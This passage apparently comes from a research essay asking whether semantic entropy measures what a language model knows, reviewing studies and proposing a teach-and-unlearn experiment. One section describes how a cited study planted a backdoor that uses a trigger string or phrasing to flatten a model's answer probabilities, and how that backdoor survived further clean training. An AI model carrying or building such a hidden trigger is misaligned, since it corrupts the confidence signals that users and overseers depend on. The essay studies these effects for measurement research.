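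The control for an ablation should ablate the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) includes a check like this, with random heads drawn from a chosen layer. It also compares replacing a head's output with zeros to replacing it with the output of another random head. If semantic entropy rose under only one of these methods, the unnatural replacement value would be a likely cause.

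Random components are still a weak control because many of them do very little, so ablating any important component would have a larger effect, whether or not it carried the target fact. A better control, proposed here, would ablate components that carry a different fact of the same type. If some heads or neurons are needed to recall one poet's birthplace and others to recall another's, ablating each group should raise semantic entropy only on questions about the corresponding poet's birthplace. General damage to the recall of birthplaces would raise it for both poets.

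The experimenter should also vary the strength of the ablation and read the answers. If a weak ablation made the model name several plausible towns, and only a strong one produced nonsense, the rise in entropy under the weak ablation would be good evidence that the model had lost knowledge. If entropy rose only once the answers stopped making sense, damage to the model would be the better explanation.

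## Can semantic entropy and knowledge come apart?

A model can know an answer and still get the question wrong, sometimes with low semantic entropy. Experimenters can also train a model to give answers that vary more or less in meaning, without any clear change in what it knows. A single value of semantic entropy is therefore weak evidence about knowledge unless we can rule out other causes. Missing knowledge could still raise semantic entropy, even if other things do too. Each case counts more against the uncertainty interpretation if the researchers showed convincingly that knowledge stayed fixed, and if the same thing happens in ordinary use.

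### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that models make despite knowing the answer. They used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find out what each model knew, they asked it every question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. For one answer the model always chose the most probable token, and for the other five it sampled at a temperature of 0.5. A question counted as known if all six answers exactly matched the reference answer, and as unknown if none did. The models knew 65% to 67% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% to 35% of those from Natural Questions. Fewer than 6% of the questions fell in between.

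They then asked the known questions again with a different introduction and only one worked example. Some introductions asked for accuracy, some imitated a particular kind of user, and some gave ordinary instructions for an assistant. Another, with deliberate typos, described two students who only needed to pass a test. The models got 3.7% to 13.9% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the dataset and the introduction. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

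Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers counted as certain. The table gives the share for two versions of Mistral 7B.

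| Dataset and model | Certain by first-token probability | Certain by semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, base model | 17.6% | 11.2% |
| TriviaQA, instruction-tuned model | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Natural Questions, base model | 39.6% | 20.0% |
| Natural Questions, instruction-tuned model | 28.7% | 31.2% |

These figures are shares of the wrong answers to known questions, so they may make confident errors seem much more common than they are. With ordinary assistant instructions, the base model gave wrong answers to about 9% of the search queries it knew, and semantic entropy was low for a fifth of those errors. Confident errors therefore affected roughly 2% of the search queries it knew, and about 0.6% of the trivia questions.

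#### Which errors count against the interpretation

The confident errors are the most worrying in practice. They technically fit the uncertainty interpretation, because the model knows the correct answer and its entropy is low, but the entropy is low because the model consistently gives a different answer. Someone who inferred from the low entropy that the model knew the correct answer would be right, but they would be mistaken to assume it had given that answer.

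The hesitant errors, which made up the other 57% to 91% of the wrong answers, are a more direct problem. In these cases, the model was uncertain about a question it had just answered correctly six times. Farquhar and colleagues treat high semantic entropy on a wrong answer as a sign of missing knowledge, but here the model seems to have the knowledge.

A defender could question whether the models really knew these answers. If knowing a fact means giving the right answer across different wordings, a model that names the Arctic fox after a harmless change of introduction doesn't fully know Greenland's national animal. The check also lets through facts that a model doesn't reliably get right. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives the right answer 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 and a single wrong answer 25% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the shares become 90% and 10%, so the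 model passes the six-answer check 59% of the time. But Simhi and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for their main measurements, and at that temperature the model's semantic entropy is 0.81 bits. A small change to the prompt could easily lead such a model to give the wrong answer.

Like the SLiCK sorting method, the check isn't independent of semantic entropy. The experiment still clearly shows that changing the introduction can change entropy while the weights stay the same.

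#### Checking the labels by steering

Simhi and colleagues used steering to test their division of questions into known and unknown. They averaged a model's activations over right answers, subtracted the average over wrong answers, and added the resulting vector to 48 attention heads while the model answered. They did this separately for errors on known and unknown questions. Such a vector can't contain the answer to each question, so it should mainly help when the model already has the answer stored.

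Steering reduced errors by up to 22% on known questions and by less than 8% on unknown ones. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. This is good evidence that the two groups differ, but it doesn't confirm that each question was labeled correctly, since about four fifths of the errors on known questions remained. The right answer may also have been a close second choice on many known questions, in which case almost any steering vector could have corrected some errors. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how many.

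The corrections on unknown questions could be lucky guesses, or the check could have missed some of what the model knew. The second explanation is plausible because Gekhman and colleagues found that ranking answers using a model's hidden states can put the right answer first even when the model never produces it in 1,000 samples.

#### Errors that recur

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier paper on the same problem, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, that 10% to 40% of errors on known questions were made with certainty above the threshold. One of the paper's two prompts imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and the other was the story about the students. Confident errors occurred on the same questions under both prompts more often than expected by chance. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, with semantic entropy as the measure, questions with confident errors under both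 prompts made up 15.7% of those with confident errors under either, compared with 3.9% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Chance variation therefore can't explain all the confident errors. On some questions, the model may have both the right answer and a particular wrong answer available, and the introduction may affect which one it gives. This would fit the weaker claim that low entropy means only that the model has a settled answer under a given prompt.

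Both papers deliberately changed prompts to find errors, so the errors users normally meet may have other causes. Human raters in *HACK* judged the ordinary assistant prompts to be neutral, but the rates above still describe only the prompts tested and don't measure how often confident errors occur in everyday use.

### A hidden trigger that flattens the probabilities

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, changed a model's uncertainty on purpose. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The trigger could be a short string, a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", or an introduction in Shakespearean style. They fine-tuned four models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained the trigger, using a loss with two parts:

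loss = λ KL(U ‖ P) + cross-entropy on the model's original answer

P is the model's distribution over the options and U is the uniform distribution. The first part pushes the options towards equal probability only when the trigger is present. The second part keeps the model's original choice the most probable.

When the trigger was the string, it raised entropy over the options on every test question for three models and on 97.2% for the fourth. This is a generous measure of success, because any increase counts. The attack also worked on medical questions that the training hadn't covered, though for Mistral 7B it succeeded on only 57.2% of them. Further fine-tuning on clean questions didn't remove the backdoor from Mistral.

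Zeng and colleagues measured option probabilities, not semantic entropy, and they describe attacks on free-form answers as an unsolved problem. This matters because a model can keep the same top-ranked option and still give different answers when it samples. For example, the trigger might leave the right option at 20% and the other five at 16% each (invented figures). The right option would still rank first, but the model would choose it on only one run in five, and the entropy over the six options would be within 0.01 bits of the maximum.

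The model presumably still knows the answer, since its first choice stays the same with the trigger and its usual confidence returns without it. This is strong evidence that uncertainty can rise without a loss of knowledge, just as it can fall when entropy neurons are ablated. The experiment provides little evidence about what raises uncertainty in models that haven't been trained this way.

### Instruction tuning

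Most people use instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow requests and give answers that people prefer. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They drew 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task, then added up the next-token entropy over each output. The average of these sums equals the combined entropy of the output's length and wording. The table shows how much this entropy changed with instruction tuning.

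| Task | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −27% | −76% | −88% |
| Coding | −61% | −61% | −97% |
| Sentence completion | −87% | −81% | −53% |
| Story writing | +2% | −64% | +29% |

Qwen's increase is smaller than its standard error, but Gemma's is not. Entropy per token fell in every case, so the total could rise only because the outputs had changed in length. For example, 100 tokens at 3 bits each total 300 bits, while 400 tokens at 1 bit each total 400 bits.

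Total entropy is calculated over strings, so an 88% fall in mathematics could mean that the model writes the same solution in fewer ways. Cheng and colleagues measured differences in meaning separately, using the distances between vectors that represent the outputs. In their statistical model, entropy per token was related to this semantic diversity nearly three times as strongly after instruction tuning as before it. Results about token entropy in a base model are therefore a poor guide to semantic entropy in a chat model.

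The study is only weak evidence that semantic entropy can fail to track what a model knows. Cheng and colleagues didn't test what the models knew, and they describe their framework as descriptive rather than causal. The base models often continued the prompt instead of answering it, so some of the fall in entropy may come from the tuned models recognising the task.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used a measure much closer to semantic entropy. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated on this measure if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Base models from half a billion to 70 billion parameters were usually well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning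 with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward, systematically broke this calibration, and asking a model to reason step by step also broke it.

Their explanation starts from the loss that base models train on. If a model were 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its most likely answers. Training should find this easy improvement as long as the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. Reinforcement learning optimises a reward instead of this loss, so it doesn't require the model to keep its confidence in line with its accuracy.

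Agreement among ten answers can therefore mean different things in a base model and in a chat model made from it. Applying the same threshold to both is a problem, but semantic entropy may still respond to knowledge within each model. Calibration, like AUROC, can't show whether learning a particular fact lowers the entropy of answers about it.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which training on human feedback also changed the confidence that models express in words, even when their performance improved.

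### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some researchers have made semantic entropy itself the target of training. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, present a method called EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization), which uses questions without any reference answers:

1. Sample several answers to a question and group them by meaning.
2. Give each answer a reward equal to its group's share of the samples.
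3. Make answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so.

Suppose seven solutions to a mathematics problem give 12 four times, 15 twice and 9 once. Solutions with these answers earn rewards of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 respectively. Only 12 earns more than the average reward of 0.43 over the seven solutions, so training favours it whether or not it is correct. The semantic entropy starts at 1.38 bits and falls to zero if training makes every solution give 12. TTRL, a related method, treats the majority answer as correct and trains the model to reproduce it.

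Semantic entropy fell steadily during EMPO training while accuracy rose. A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly above the 46.8% it reached when Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded it for correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult questions, another 7-billion-parameter model improved from 32.1% to 50.1%.

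These gains don't show that the models learned anything new. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 46.8%, so most of the improvement was available without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues also compared how often the trained and original models solved a mathematics problem at least once in k attempts. The trained model did better when k was small, but the original model often caught up or overtook it when k reached the tens or hundreds. They conclude that training mainly helped the model select solutions it could already produce. As with leak@k, guessing may account for some of the original model's successes at large k.

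If their conclusion is correct, semantic entropy fell while the model's underlying ability stayed much the same. A defender of the uncertainty interpretation could say that the model had become better at using what it knew, since its accuracy rose too. This is harder to argue when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could earn the reward by becoming confident in such an answer, so they leave out questions whose entropy is very high or very low. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a wrong answer can also have a modest majority.

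Zhang and colleagues studied reasoning and didn't measure knowledge of individual facts before and after training. A direct test, proposed here, would apply the same reward to factual questions that a model usually gets wrong, then test the model on the consequences of each fact. If entropy fell to zero but performance on the questions about consequences stayed the same, low entropy in that model would show only that it had learned to give consistent answers.

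*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training a model so that the level of agreement among its answers matches how often they are right, instead of pushing agreement as high as possible. This could make semantic entropy more useful for detecting errors. But the training would also create the link between entropy and accuracy, so such a model would be a poor choice for testing whether that link arises by itself.

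### The disturbed thermometer

Defenders of the uncertainty interpretation can reply that a backdoor could raise a model's semantic entropy even if missing knowledge were the usual cause of high entropy in ordinary models. Similarly, a thermometer with a match under its bulb gives the wrong temperature for the room, but this doesn't show that thermometers can't measure room temperature.

This reply works when the disturbance doesn't occur in normal use. It answers the backdoor case, because somebody has to plant a backdoor. It also answers the cases of EMPO and the unlearning methods that lower entropy by design, provided we know that the model hasn't had such training. Someone who downloads a model of unknown origin can't rely on this reply.

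The reply is weaker against instruction tuning, because almost every chat model in normal use has been through it. If instruction tuning lowered semantic entropy in the same proportion on every question, we could still compare questions within one model. But Cheng and colleagues found changes in total entropy that ranged from −97% to +29% across tasks and models. If semantic entropy changes as unevenly, we can't safely compare different kinds of question. Comparing one question before and after a model learns the answer avoids much of this problem, as long as the teaching doesn't also change the model's general confidence.

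The reply mostly fails against *HACK*, because a request for accurate answers is an ordinary prompt. Confident errors were rare on questions the model knew, which is a fair point in defense of semantic entropy. But for the base version of Mistral, hesitant errors on those questions were four to eight times as common, and these errors conflict with the claim that high entropy shows missing knowledge.

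The best remaining defence is to claim only that semantic entropy measures whether a model can reach an answer from a particular prompt. This narrower claim is compatible with everything Simhi and colleagues found about hesitant errors, but it rules out one of the measure's more valuable uses, testing whether a model has forgotten a dangerous fact. High entropy on one prompt couldn't show that the fact was gone, because the model might still produce it after a different introduction.

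## How should a decisive experiment be run, and what would count as failure?

A decisive experiment would teach a model many facts, remove half of them, and compare semantic entropy on those facts with entropy on similar facts the model never learned. It would also measure the model's knowledge without using its sampled answers. No published study does all of this, so the protocol below is a proposal. Its numbers are invented except those taken from named studies.

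### Choosing facts the model doesn't know

The protocol uses two banks of 1,000 questions. The first is about invented subjects, so the experimenter fully controls what the model has read about them. The second is about obscure real subjects, which are needed to compare true with false teaching because nothing about an invented subject is true or false outside the experiment.

A language model can write the invented facts. For *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), a small model wrote questions and answers on 100 topics, such as fictional lighthouses and their keepers. A program discarded duplicates, questions that left out the subject's name, and answers longer than eight words. The program didn't check whether the subjects were fictional, so an experimenter would need to search for each name.

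*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) screened its questions more carefully. GPT-4o invented events, then wrote documents about them and questions about the documents. It then tried to answer each question both with and without the document. For its multiple-choice tests, *FictionalQA* kept only the questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the document.

This screen should also be run on the model under test, and it should allow for lucky guesses. If a question has eight plausible answers, a model that knows nothing will be right about one time in eight. A better check is to replace the subject's name with another invented name and ask again. If the spread of answers stays the same, the model knows nothing specific about either subject.

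The same answers show the model's prior over answers. The experimenter should keep invented questions on which this prior is fairly even, because a model that starts with a confident wrong guess can become more uncertain as it learns. Questions from the real bank are suitable if the model answers them correctly in 10% to 40% of samples.

### Assigning the facts

Within each bank, the experimenter assigns 250 facts at random to each of four arms.

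| Bank | Arm | What the training documents contain |
|---|---|---|
| Real | True | The right answer |
| Real | False | A plausible wrong answer |
| Invented | One answer | One founder of a society, for example |
| Invented | Two answers | Two founders, mentioned equally often |
| Both | Sham | The same subject, without the answer |
| Both | Untouched | Nothing about the subject |

Sham documents need their own check, because a biography that leaves out a poet's birthplace may still hint at it by mentioning his Yorkshire childhood. A strong model should try to answer the question from the sham documents, and the experimenter should rewrite any that give the answer away.

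The experimenter then trains four copies of the model and rotates the arms, so that each fact is in a different arm in each copy. A fact that one copy learns is a sham fact in a second and an untouched fact in a third. The second and third copies serve as baselines for that fact, because they are never taught it but have had just as much training on other facts. Rotation also keeps an unusually easy fact from favouring one arm.

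The arms may still affect one another. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained a model on documents about fictional events, and it improved almost as much on multiple-choice questions about events it had never read about as on questions about the events it had. They suspect that the documents overlapped more than they intended, and they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from learning facts and how much from learning the documents' style. An experimenter should therefore look for names and answers that recur across arms, and compare every gain in knowledge with the gain on sham facts.

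### Teaching and removing them

The training documents should be varied. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. Training on structured lists of the same facts improved multiple-choice accuracy least, although the model had memorised most of the lists.

They also kept the fictional documents to 5% of the training text and filled the rest with ordinary web pages. When they raised the share to 50% or 100%, the model seemed only to memorise the documents word for word. Slocum and colleagues succeeded with 50%, perhaps because they had so many documents for each claim. The experimenter should choose the mixture in a pilot study, using facts that won't appear in the main experiment.

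Each taught fact should appear in 2, 8 or 32 documents, with the number assigned at random, and sham subjects should appear in matching numbers of documents. All three levels should be in the same training run, so that they don't differ in the total amount of training.

Another copy, trained only on the web pages, would show what effect they have on their own. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment, the model became worse at predicting answers to real trivia questions when trained on the mixture of fiction and web pages. A similar decline occurred when they trained on web pages alone, so the fiction may not have caused it.

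The experimenter then makes each copy of the model unlearn a random half of the facts it was taught. The unlearning method must not include entropy in its objective or train the model to refuse, since either would determine the result in advance. Negative preference optimisation does neither, but it may leave some knowledge behind.

Facts taught this way may also be easier to remove than facts from the original training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found signs that tests on facts learned in later fine-tuning make unlearning look more robust than it is. Easier removal could make the test of semantic entropy cleaner, but a success wouldn't show that the measure can verify that dangerous knowledge from pre-training has been removed.

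The experimenter samples answers before training, after teaching and after removal, using three wordings of each question that don't appear in the training documents. They should report entropy for each wording and for all three together. After removal, some prompts should also include worked examples. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two unlearning methods and found that five worked examples or a simple rewording could raise accuracy on supposedly removed knowledge more than tenfold.

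### Checking knowledge without the sampled answers

Suppose an experimenter draws ten answers and counts the model as knowing the fact if at least eight of them agree. The entropy of those answers is then at most 0.92 bits, the value when eight agree and the other two differ from them and from each other. If seven or fewer agree, the entropy is at least 0.88 bits. The entropies of known and unknown questions therefore hardly overlap, and the AUROC for telling them apart will be close to 1 for any model, because the knowledge label and the entropy are both calculated from agreement among the same answers.

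Requiring the eight answers to be correct reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since every known question will still have low entropy by definition. Drawing a second set of ten answers doesn't solve it either. Both sets would come from the same distribution, so a question with consistent answers in one would usually have consistent answers in the other.

The manipulation checks therefore need other evidence. Four kinds are available, and each can fail in a different way.

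#### Multiple choice

The experimenter lists the taught answer with three wrong ones of the same type, shuffles the order several times, and records the probability the model assigns to each option. The wrong options should be answers to other taught questions, so that the model can't succeed just by picking a name it has read recently.

A model can recognise an answer that it can't produce, so this check can detect knowledge that the free-form test misses. But recognition is a fairly weak kind of knowledge, and higher scores could reflect the gains from style that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found. An improvement should count only if it exceeds the improvement on sham facts.

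#### Two-step inference

A model that has learned a poet was born in Hull should be able to name the county of his birth. The question must not mention Hull, and the experimenter must first confirm that the model knows which county Hull is in. Slocum and colleagues also used rough numerical estimates that would change if the model believed a claim. For example, a belief about gravity affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

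Failing this check doesn't show that a model lacks the fact. The models that Dai and colleagues trained could recite nearly all their new facts but usually couldn't combine two of them. Passing is still good evidence that the model can use the fact.

#### Internal probes

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions unrelated to their implanted claims. They then applied the probe to pairs of statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the real answer. They counted a claim as believed if the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the real one as false.

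This probe never uses the model's sampled answers to the target question, which is an advantage. But claims that appeared only in the model's prompt also did well on it, even though the model often gave them up when challenged. The probe should therefore never be the only check.

In a stricter version, Slocum and colleagues looked for any linear difference between false implanted claims and true statements. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones.

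Slocum and colleagues caution that such a difference needn't mean disbelief. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have picked up traces of those words. The true arm of the proposed experiment helps test this explanation, because a probe can't rely on style alone to separate true facts from false ones if both come from documents in the same style.

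#### Speed of relearning

After removing the facts, the experimenter can teach them again and count the training steps until the model gets them right. If a never-taught copy needs 40 steps and the unlearned copy needs 5, the unlearned copy probably kept much of what it had learned. The experimenter must run this test on duplicates of the models, since relearning changes the weights.

In a stricter test, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were meant to forget, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Retraining restored 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy, which suggests that unlearning had mostly made the facts harder to retrieve. The same test would work well with invented facts, because one poet's birthplace gives no information about another's.

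Even unrelated training can bring back unlearned facts. Doshi and Stickland found that it restored almost all the performance lost to unlearning. The experimenter should therefore train a second copy of the model on ordinary text, then repeat the checks.

### A worked example

Suppose that the invented questions all start with an average entropy of 1.9 bits, and that the four groups change as follows.

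| Facts | Before | After teaching | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, then removed | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Taught and kept | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sham | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Untouched | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Entropy on the taught facts falls by 1.6 bits, but entropy on the sham facts falls by 0.7 bits without the model learning any of the answers. The effect of teaching the facts is therefore

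(1.9 − 0.3) − (1.9 − 1.2) = 0.9 bits

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. It assumes that entropy on the taught facts would also have fallen by 0.7 bits if the documents had left out the answers. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable, but it would be doubtful if the experimenter had chosen which facts to teach.

Of the other 0.7 bits, 0.4 must come from a general change in the model, because entropy falls by that much even on the untouched facts, whose subjects the model read nothing about. The remaining 0.3 bits come from reading about a subject without learning the answer, perhaps because a familiar name makes the model more likely to settle on one guess.

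After removal, entropy rises by 0.8 bits on the removed facts and 0.1 bits on those the model was meant to keep, a difference of 0.7 bits. A complete reversal would have given a difference of 0.9. Entropy on the removed facts ends at 1.1 bits, slightly below the 1.3 bits on the sham facts, so the model may still have some of the knowledge. The relearning test would help show whether it does.

If the change in entropy varies between facts with a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, 250 facts in each of two arms give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 bits between the arms' averages. This calculation treats the facts as independent, which they aren't quite, because all the facts in one copy of the model share the same training run. The experimenter should therefore repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds and report how much the effect varies between runs.

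The calculation is also harder to interpret when groups start at different entropies, because a question that starts at 0.5 bits can't lose 0.9 bits. Comparisons between the real and invented banks should therefore use questions with similar starting entropies.

### Estimating entropy from a small sample

Entropy estimated by counting ten sampled answers cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and this limit can hide most of an effect. If a model starts with 100 equally likely answers and learns enough to narrow them to ten, its true entropy falls by about 3.3 bits, from 6.64 to 3.32. The average estimate from ten samples falls by only about 0.7 bits, from 3.23 to 2.55.

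Subtracting the sham arm leaves some of the bias, because small samples underestimate high entropies more than low ones, and the sham facts end with higher entropy than the taught ones. The measured effect of teaching will therefore usually be too small.

Several estimators correct for answers that the sample missed. One comes from ecology, where researchers have to estimate the diversity of species from a few specimens. The Chao–Shen estimator starts from the number of meanings that appear exactly once, f, in a sample of n answers:

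C = 1 − f/n

H = −Σ C p log(C p) / [1 − (1 − C p)ⁿ]

C is an estimate of the total probability of the meanings that have already appeared, and p is a meaning's share of the sample. Multiplying p by C leaves room for unseen meanings. The denominator gives rare meanings extra weight, because other meanings just as rare have probably gone unseen. If all ten answers differ in meaning, C is zero and the formula can't be used.

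*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* proposes a hybrid that also uses the similarity between answers to estimate how many meanings are possible. The table shows the hybrid's mean squared error for Llama 3.1 8B with ten samples, measured against the likelihood-weighted semantic entropy of 100 samples.

| Estimator | HotpotQA (general questions) | BioASQ (biomedical questions) |
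|---|---|---|
| Counted shares | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| Hybrid | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all five models and four datasets tested, but the errors that remain are still large.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the missing probability differently, by searching for a self-consistent value, meaning that if that much probability were missing, a sample of this size would be expected to miss about that much. They compared their estimator with seven others on 72 simulated distributions with known entropy. With ten samples and 20 to 50 equally likely answers, the typical error was 1.39 for counted shares, 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 0.49 for SENECA. These values appear to use natural logarithms, so the error fell from about 2 bits with counted shares to 0.7 with SENECA. With ten or fewer possible answers, the improvement was only from 0.33 to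 0.25.

No estimator is unbiased for every distribution, and some corrections can overestimate entropy when it is low, as it should be after successful teaching. Suppose a model gives the taught answer 99% of the time, so its true entropy is 0.08 bits, but one of ten samples contains a different answer. Entropy calculated from the counted shares is 0.47 bits, and the Chao–Shen correction raises this to 0.76. The hybrid's estimates were also about ten times too high on three questions for Gemma 3 12B. McCabe and Huang's estimator gives the same result as counted shares when all ten answers agree, so it can't be used to detect that a model is consistently wrong.

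In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025), a Bayesian estimator starts with a prior over how many meanings a question has, learned from 200 other prompts. It then updates this prior using the answers and their probabilities, and draws more samples for questions where its estimate is still uncertain. It detected errors as well as the usual method with 59% as many samples, but Ciosek and colleagues judged it by AUROC, not by how close it came to the true entropy.

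Its flexibility would be a drawback in this experiment. Questions with consistent answers would get fewer samples, so the taught and sham arms could have different biases. Expectations learned from the original model might also be wrong for the trained one.

The simplest solution is to draw 100 samples for every question in every arm. For 16 equally likely answers, this reduces the average underestimate from 1.2 bits to about 0.1. The experimenter can still report results for the first ten samples, for comparison with earlier work, and add one corrected estimate chosen in advance.

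### Grouping errors and refusals

A judge that puts two wordings of the same answer in separate groups raises the entropy, which is the opposite of the effect of small samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares automatic grouping with a person's labels. On questions where the person put all the answers in one group, a language model agreed with the person on about 80% of answer pairs and a smaller classifier on about 89%.

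Wrongly separating one of ten answers from the other nine mislabels 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%. This raises semantic entropy from zero to 0.47 bits, half the effect of teaching in the worked example.

Training could change how often the judge makes mistakes. If a model learns to answer "Hull" where it used to write a full sentence, the judge will make fewer mistakes, and entropy will fall even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Questions with short answers from a known list largely avoid this problem, because a program can match each answer to the list and its accepted spellings. A person should also check a sample of answers from each arm without knowing which arm they came from.

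The experiment needs to treat refusals separately because teaching a model can make it refuse less often. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events that happened after the model's training data ended, the original model refused about 50% of the time and the fine-tuned model about 20%. The researchers excluded these refusals from scoring.

Suppose a model refuses on five of ten runs and names a different town on each of the other five. After training, it refuses twice and says "Hull" eight times. Entropy falls from 2.16 bits to 0.72 if refusals count as a separate meaning, and from 2.32 bits to zero if they are excluded. The experimenter should therefore report refusals separately, as after unlearning, and keep sampling until there are 100 answers that aren't refusals. Using a base model would avoid most of this problem.

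### Results that would count as failure

The experimenter should publish the criteria before training begins. Here, a teaching effect of less than 0.3 bits counts as negligible. To show that the effect is negligible, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 0.3 bits. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough, because a small or noisy experiment would easily produce one.

The strong reading holds that semantic entropy measures missing knowledge, and the weak reading that it measures only how widely the model's answers spread.

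| Result | Counts against |
|---|---|
| The model has learned the facts, but the teaching effect is negligible | Strong reading |
| The model accepts a false answer, but entropy rises | Strong reading |
| False answers lower entropy as much as true ones | Strong reading, if knowledge has to be true |
| The model accepts both of two right answers, and entropy stays near 1 bit | Strong reading, unless it covers only questions with one right answer |
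| The checks find that a fact is gone, but entropy stays low | Strong reading |
| The checks still find a removed fact, but entropy returns to the never-taught level | Strong reading |
| Semantic entropy changes, but the exact probabilities of the answers don't | Weak reading |
| The model accepts both right answers but always gives the same one | Neither |
| The checks show that the model didn't learn the facts | Neither |

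The weak reading is hard to refute because semantic entropy is calculated from the spread of the answers. This reading can fail only if there is an error in getting from the model's probabilities to the final number, such as grouping answers incorrectly. When the answers are short and come from a known list, the experimenter can check for such errors by adding up the probabilities of each answer's accepted spellings and calculating the entropy directly.

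Establishing the strong reading would require all four of its predictions to hold, including the one about unrelated facts, which the untouched arm tests.

Before looking at any entropies, the experimenter should use the manipulation checks to decide which facts the model learned. A second analysis should also include the facts that failed the checks, because leaving them out can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, the facts that passed might be only the easiest ones, which might have had unusual entropies from the start.

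### Blaming something else

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, so when it fails, a defender can always blame one of those. If teaching a model 250 facts doesn't change its semantic entropy, someone who accepts the strong reading can say the model didn't really learn the facts, that ten samples were too few, or that the judge grouped the answers badly.

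These are all reasonable objections to a careless experiment, so the protocol tests each assumption separately and sets the standard in advance. If the model chooses the taught answer on 95% of multiple-choice questions, against 30% for sham facts, the objection that it learned nothing is no longer plausible. The 100 samples and the directly calculated probabilities make the other two objections implausible as well.

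A critic can dismiss a success in a similar way. Fine-tuning changes millions of weights, so it may be what philosophers call a "fat-handed" intervention, one that affects other causes of the outcome along with its target. Entropy might fall because answers got shorter, probabilities got sharper or a name became familiar. The untouched arm measures changes that affect every question, and the sham arm also includes those that come from reading about the subject. To attribute the remaining 0.9 bits to something other than knowledge, a critic has to name a cause that affects only the questions whose answers were in the documents.

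Neither control would reveal whether the model has learned only a shortcut from the poet's name to the word "Hull", as some edited models seem to do. The two-step questions are the main protection against this, along with negated statements.

After removal, entropy might rise only because unlearning damaged the model. Doshi and Stickland found that unlearning noticeably reduced general capabilities, more so with one of their two methods. The best control is the set of facts the model was meant to keep, because they come from the same kind of documents and the model was taught them just as much as the removed facts. If their entropy rises as much as that of the removed facts, the experiment has shown that unlearning damaged the model, but not whether entropy tracks knowledge.

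The hardest excuse to rule out is about what counts as knowing. If the model passes the multiple-choice check but fails the two-step check, a defender of semantic entropy can explain either result, saying that recognising an answer isn't knowledge if entropy stays high, or that it is if entropy falls. To prevent this, the experimenter should name one check as the main test of knowledge and analyse the others separately. Two-step inference is the better choice for testing usable knowledge, provided a pilot study shows that the model can combine facts at all. Otherwise multiple choice is safer, but the conclusion should be limited to whether semantic entropy tracks what the model can recognise.
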